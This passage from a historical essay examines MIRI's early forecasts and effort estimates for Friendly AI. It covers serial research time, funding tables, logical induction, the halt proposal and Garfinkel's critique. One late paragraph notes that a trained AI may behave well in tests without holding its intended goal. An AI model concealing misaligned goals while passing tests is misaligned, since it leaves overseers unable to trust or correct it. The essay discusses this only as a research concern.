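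Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in a passage quoted in the discussion, that there was only a "relatively small region of possibility" in which not working on Friendly AI would help. He reasoned that if AI was much harder than improving human intelligence, his work would do no harm. A reader pointed out a case he had overlooked, in which unsafe AI and improving human intelligence are about equally hard and Friendly AI is much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take resources from improving human intelligence, the better option, and might leak ideas to careless developers. The reply is strong because it requires only that Friendliness be difficult, which the Institute believed.

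Wei Dai's idea of a minimum intelligence is more doubtful. A commenter noted that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how they got from windmills to space shuttles. So a less able group might solve the same problem given more time. The history of mathematics could provide some evidence, by showing how often average specialists with better tools and earlier results to build on solved problems that had defeated the ablest people of their time.

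### Serial research time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that hiring more people would save less time in Friendly AI than in other AI research. He thought that Friendly AI needed more serial research time, which extra people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. A theory of stable self-improvement may affect every part of the design, so the designers need it before they can settle the parts. Developers of an unsafe AI can combine many separate improvements without such a theory.

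As an illustration, suppose that a project needs 20 researcher-years of work. Researchers must do 10 of those years in sequence and can share the other 10. With *n* researchers, the project takes 10 + 10/*n* years:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 10.1 |

No number of researchers finishes in under 10 years. Going from 10 researchers to 100 saves less than a year.

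Ordinary programming seems easier to divide among people. Reason, the subscriber who had urged the Institute to open its code in 2001, claimed that programmers spend at least 80% of their time completing things that someone has already specified and prototyped. If a team can share 80% of the work, adding people can make the project go up to five times as fast as it would with one person, compared with at most twice as fast in the illustration, where they can share only half.

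Now suppose that the Friendly AI project has 10 researchers. A rival with 100 researchers is building an unsafe AI, which needs 1,000 researcher-years, only 2 of them in sequence. Then economic growth allows both projects to double their staff:

| | Friendly AI | Unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff | 11 years | About 12 years |
| Double the staff | 10.5 years | About 7 years |

In this invented example, Friendly AI wins narrowly with the original staff but loses by more than three years after both sides grow equally. Because equal growth can favour one side in this way, Yudkowsky thought that slower economic growth might be good news. He would have preferred unsafe AI to arrive by default in 2055 rather than 2035, though he was not forecasting either date. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, because the effect would be very small and many of the methods were risky.

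In the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano objected that the argument depended on a long list of claims. He would not give any of them more than even odds, and he thought the chance that they were all true was below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event, including the moon landing, look improbable by listing supposed steps and leaving out other routes to the same result. He gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (about 67% to 80%) that Friendly AI is harder to share out, and admitted that this was the main weak point in his case.

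Another commenter noted that researchers already have institutions, such as peer review, that help them share work that seems naturally sequential. The illustration's fixed 10 years may also be misleading when the work is a search for ideas. Suppose one step needs an idea that each researcher has a 10% chance of finding in any year. One person would need ten years on average. Ten people searching independently would have a 65% chance each year and would need about a year and a half on average. They would still have to finish this step before starting the next, but they would finish it sooner.

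Someone who works twice as fast as an average researcher could also do the 10 sequential years of work in five, which a hundred average researchers could not do. The need for serial research time therefore supports the Institute's search for exceptional people more than it supports keeping a team small.

Yudkowsky thought stable self-improvement would probably take the most time, but Wei Dai thought giving the AI the right values might be harder. Wei Dai considered that problem more philosophical, and believed humanity had far more technical than philosophical talent left to recruit. He also suggested that an AI might design one completely new successor and transfer its values to it, instead of rewriting itself a billion times. If so, progress on self-modification would not necessarily shorten the whole project.

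The need to do some research in sequence could also slow the rivals. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers AI systems that have taken over AI research. If they cannot work in parallel well enough, progress accelerates less, and strict limits could prevent an intelligence explosion altogether. But each system might also become a better researcher. Yudkowsky expected both a long sequence of safety research and a very rapid intelligence explosion. Both can be true only if AI research is easier to do in parallel than safety research, or if AIs complete its sequential steps much faster than people do.

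The argument never received the detailed treatment its importance deserved. A later forum question, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, came from someone who had seen Yudkowsky make the claim several times but could not find an article that explained it. One answer pointed to the 2013 post, and another to an interview in which Christiano seems to reject the claim.

Researchers could test it by tracing which results depend on earlier ones and how long each step took, then comparing the longest chains of dependent results in safety work and in ordinary AI. In 2013, MIRI had not been doing technical research long enough for this test.

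## How the estimates compare with what followed

By the end of 2020, the last year in the Institute's 2001 forecast, nobody had built an AI that surpassed humans in general, so the forecast date was wrong. The plans are harder to judge because they assumed money and people that the Institute may never have had.

### Spending and research staff to 2013

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a tax return for every year from 2000, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the totals from 2010:

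| Year | Income | Spending | Of which pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 | $201,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $321,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $428,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $301,000 |

Spending over these four years totaled $3.6 million, but the figures for earlier years are less certain. According to *SIAI*, donations grew steadily and rose sharply in 2006, and the Institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, told Karnofsky that it took in $631,794 in 2009. If it took in no more than that in any earlier year, it spent at most about $2.5 million from 2006 to 2009, and much less before then. Its total spending from 2000 to 2013 was therefore probably between $4.5 million and $6.5 million.

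Much of this money did not pay for research. The 2007 Singularity Summit cost about $100,000, and the Institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. Spending fell by almost half in 2013, after the Institute had sold the Summit and handed off its rationality training. That year, the first in which it prioritized mathematics, MIRI saved more than it spent. This is consistent with its staff's statement in 2011 that they had no immediate plans for using more money.

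The number of researchers depends on whether the count includes everyone mentioned below or only those working on the design of an AI or the theory of Friendliness. In February 2011 Yudkowsky was writing his books, while Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on general AI, in return for room, board and $1,500 a month. A commenter on *SIAI* described the AI work of Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff as a separate "box" from the Institute's other activities.

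| Period | Main researchers | Researcher-years, broad count | Researcher-years, narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 to 2005 | Yudkowsky, with one confirmed colleague by 2004 | 5 to 8 | 4 to 7 |
| 2006 to 2008 | Yudkowsky, Goertzel from 2007, and eleven interns in summer 2008 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 2009 to 2012 | Yudkowsky, Salamon, Herreshoff and several others, with visiting fellows | 12 to 24 | 3 to 8 |
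| 2013 | Yudkowsky and the workshop participants | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Total | | 23 to 43 | 10 to 22 |

These ranges are rough guesses, mainly because it is unclear how much research the visiting fellows did and how Yudkowsky divided his time between AI and writing about rationality. The payroll offers a partial check. At Yudkowsky's 2011 salary of $80,000, all the pay from 2010 to 2013, including the administrators', would have covered about 16 person-years of work. The higher figures can be right only if many people worked for much less, as the fellows did.

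### The plans against those resources

The plan of January 2000 began with two developers working for three years on up to $300,000. The Institute eventually raised far more, but by then it had dropped the plan. The next funding level, about $10 million, was to pay for development teams, but the Institute had not spent that much in total by 2013. The new industry that was supposed to do most of the work never appeared, and the Institute had stopped trying to create it. Flare was the only part of the plan that anyone tried.

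The deadline that was the plan's reason for hurrying was mistaken, since no nanotechnological weapons were on the way in 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised at about twenty, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". That guess is firmer than the roughly even odds he gave in the plan.

The private team of 2000 to 2004 never got as far as programming. The hiring page contains a more careful claim about effort than the forecast does. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage from the page in which Yudkowsky described a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the time needed to build the AI, the number of people, and how clever they had to be. He thought the successor to his *Levels of Organization* theory would save time and perhaps let the project manage with fewer people,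 but "those few people will have to be brilliant". The Institute would have needed both the finished theory and the team to test this, so the claim that a small team could succeed is untested, although the dates attached to it were wrong.

In 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had few impressive results partly because they had done "a lot of changing paths". They gave the example of Flare, which they thought could have taken off, but which Yudkowsky later decided was "the wrong problem to be solving". As a more modest test, Karnofsky suggested that if the Institute had unusual insight into general AI, it should be able to outdo other people's work in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that publishing generally useful knowledge might help someone build an unsafe AI. They may have been right about the danger, but their caution meant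 that nobody could check the design by its partial results.

The third position came closest to being tested, though only after 2013. The staff's rough budget in 2011 was several million dollars a year. ProPublica records that MIRI spent $3.7 million in 2018 and between $5.3 million and $7.7 million in each of the next four years, or $29.6 million over the five years. According to MIRI, its largest donors include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and several people who had made money from cryptocurrency.

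Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees at MIRI in December 2022, and MIRI spent $5.3 million that year. In 2010, Goertzel had asked for 33 people and $5 million a year. The two groups did very different work, and not all of MIRI's employees were researchers, so the comparison doesn't test his plan. But MIRI eventually had about as many people as the early plans for a small project called for.

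MIRI did not solve the problem with these resources. That outcome doesn't clearly refute the 2011 estimate, because the staff made the budget conditional on having "the right groundwork and the right team" and did not say how many years the project would take. The outcome does count against any hope that a few years of generous funding would be enough. The fourth position, adopted in 2012 and 2013, included no total, so its results can be compared only with its aims.

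### What the mathematical research produced

One aim of the 2013 workshops was to understand how an agent should reason when it can't work out every consequence of what it believes. For example, a person with no time to calculate the quadrillionth digit of pi would reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, including the digit.

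In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others published *Logical Induction*, which Timelines Wiki calls a major breakthrough. Their method treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a betting market, set so that no bettor with limited computing time can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. The prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern that such a bettor could otherwise exploit forever. A computer can calculate these probabilities, unlike those in the November 2012 result, but the calculation would take far too long to be useful in a real AI.

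The 2018 series *Embedded Agency* deals with agents that are part of the world they are reasoning about, one of the gaps Muehlhauser had pointed out in Solomonoff induction. In 2021 Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, introduced "finite factored sets", a new approach to inferring causes from data. Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that work on causal inference had already reached engineering, but Garrabrant was still finding new mathematics in it.

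These results made some of the problems clearer, as the Institute had hoped in 2013. In 2017 MIRI also began to explore more engineering-heavy research, after its leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Outsiders can't judge all of MIRI's work, because in 2018 it adopted a policy of not disclosing research by default.

The field now calls the Friendly AI problem "alignment", meaning making an AI's goals match human values. MIRI writes that progress on alignment "continued to move slowly" both in its own work and elsewhere, and that by 2020 its leaders doubted that the existing research would produce results in time. It now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI.

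The judgement is about timing, so it leaves open whether the mathematics was sound or might help if AI developed more slowly. MIRI is also trying to persuade governments to stop AI development, and a bleak account of the research supports that campaign. But MIRI lost hope before it turned to campaigning. It began to change course in 2020 and shifted much of its work to public communication only in 2023.

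### A condition instead of a date

MIRI now holds that people should stop all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and announced research on an "Off Switch".

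MIRI gives no number of years for the halt. It instead sets a condition, much as the 2004 bulletin required a sufficiently complete theory before the Institute's own programming could begin. The new condition, however, applies to everyone. A government considering such a halt would want to know whether it might last ten years or a hundred, and who would decide that the problem had been solved. MIRI is consistent in leaving the length open, since it thinks that going ahead too early would lead to human extinction. On that view, even a long halt would be the better choice, despite its serious drawbacks.

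In January 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AI so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. MIRI now expects disaster from AI and wants to delay it, which would give alignment research more time. MIRI's current position is closer to what Hibbard and Wei Dai proposed.

In 2003, Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard that officials could not judge whether a design was safe. A complete halt partly avoids this objection, because inspectors would only need to find out whether someone was building an advanced AI. The objection still applies to lifting the halt, because someone will have to judge a proposed solution.

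### Garfinkel's essay and the early forecasts

People have also cited the early estimates when arguing about how far to trust Yudkowsky. By 2022 he was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, responded that year with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but defer to his estimates no more than to those of any other clever person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

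Garfinkel considered two examples fairly clear failures: the expectation of nanotechnology by 2010 and the Institute's 2001 forecast. He included several more disputable cases, such as Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He admitted that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and that the record would look better in a fuller survey. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay.

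The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that most people have no comparable failures only because they never made any large claims. He wrote that for someone working on a new subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he proposed correcting for this and still giving considerable weight to Yudkowsky's worldview, since very few people had produced so many important ideas.

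Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people who have to make decisions need the numbers as well as the ideas. He gave the example of preventing a pandemic that could end humanity. This work matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, but in half of them if the chance is 50%. The same reasoning applies to estimates of effort. A donor in 2001 who wanted to know whether a small team could build a seed AI in ten years needed an accurate answer, which even an original thinker might not give.

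One defence of Yudkowsky is that it is unfair to use his early work against him, because he was in his early twenties when he wrote it and has since publicly disowned it. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had disavowed everything from before 2003, but remembered him writing about why he took so long to see the danger of AI, not about his failures as a forecaster. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also explains why he had claimed to be readier to build an AI than he was.

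The retraction covers the plan of January 2000 and the 2001 forecast, but it doesn't clearly cover the 2003 hiring page, on which Yudkowsky still expected a few brilliant people to be enough. In 2017 Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who wrote *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, asked him whether he was retracting that page or saw it as a scientist might see an old paper, thinking that "science moves on". Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said it was more like the second. His answer suggests that he saw the page as out of date rather than as a mistake he needed to disown, but it is weak evidence because it was a quick private reply that Kaufman reported in a footnote.

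Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. His two clearest examples are still good evidence that Yudkowsky's early dates were too confident. They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of how many people a project needs, because he rarely gave a number.

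### Designed by hand or trained

In the first three positions, Yudkowsky and the Institute assumed that people would design the AI by hand, at least until it could take over the design work. Even the mathematicians were to work out a theory from which someone could write the program. Developers now make the most capable AI systems mainly by training them.

A very small example shows the difference. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a number, *w*, and should answer 6 when the input is 2. A programmer designing it by hand would work out that *w* must be 3 and write that down. A programmer who trains it can start with any value, such as 1, and add a rule for reducing the error:

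1. With *w* = 1, the program answers 2, which is 4 too low.
2. The rule adds a fifth of the error to *w*, which becomes 1.8. The program now answers 3.6.
3. The next error is 2.4, so *w* becomes 2.28 and the answer rises to 4.56.
4. After many more steps, *w* is very close to 3.

The programmer wrote the rule and supplied the example, but did not write the 3. A large modern system has billions of such numbers, and training adjusts them using an enormous number of examples. People still design the system's overall structure and choose its training data, but they don't write its knowledge of grammar or chemistry, and often can't say which numbers contain it.

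In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small group finding some deep insights and building a self-improving AI in a basement. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge, which Hanson called "content". Garfinkel judged that Hanson's view fitted later progress better, since that progress had needed huge amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson had not foreseen how modern AI systems would be trained either, and he had praised Cyc, which Garfinkel considered a dead end.

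Yudkowsky argued that the program for a mind need not be very large, because a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that this might be true and estimated that about ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system with a person's abilities, but he pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle. Yudkowsky could have been roughly right about the size of the program and still have greatly underestimated the project, if the program needs vast computers and a large part of what people have written.

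It is partly true that the old estimates were about a different task. Nobody has shown that a small team with the right design could not build a seed AI by hand, and the success of training doesn't show it. But the Institute also claimed that this was a promising way to reach the goal first, which looks weak now that developers have made capable systems another way, while Cyc and the Institute's own design produced nothing comparable. The distinction is an even weaker defense of the 2001 forecast, because that forecast gave a date for when the AI would arrive.

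The estimates for Friendliness are harder to apply to trained systems. The vaccine refrigerator's proof about its successor started from the successor's code, but a trained system usually has no line of code that states its goal, so such a proof would lack a starting point. The people who train the system also can't be sure that it has acquired the goal they intended, even if it behaves well in tests. Friendliness may therefore be harder to achieve in a trained system than in a hand-designed AI.

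Another part of the work may be easier now, because a system trained on a great deal of human writing learns much about what people mean and want without anyone defining it. No programmer could have arranged that in 2001. Developers still have to make the system care about those things, a problem *Creating Friendly AI* also left unsolved.

Most of the 2013 workshops studied idealised agents that reason by logic. Yudkowsky argued, against Sinick, that ideas carry over from one kind of AI to another. How much the workshops' research can help make trained systems safe depends largely on whether Yudkowsky was right.
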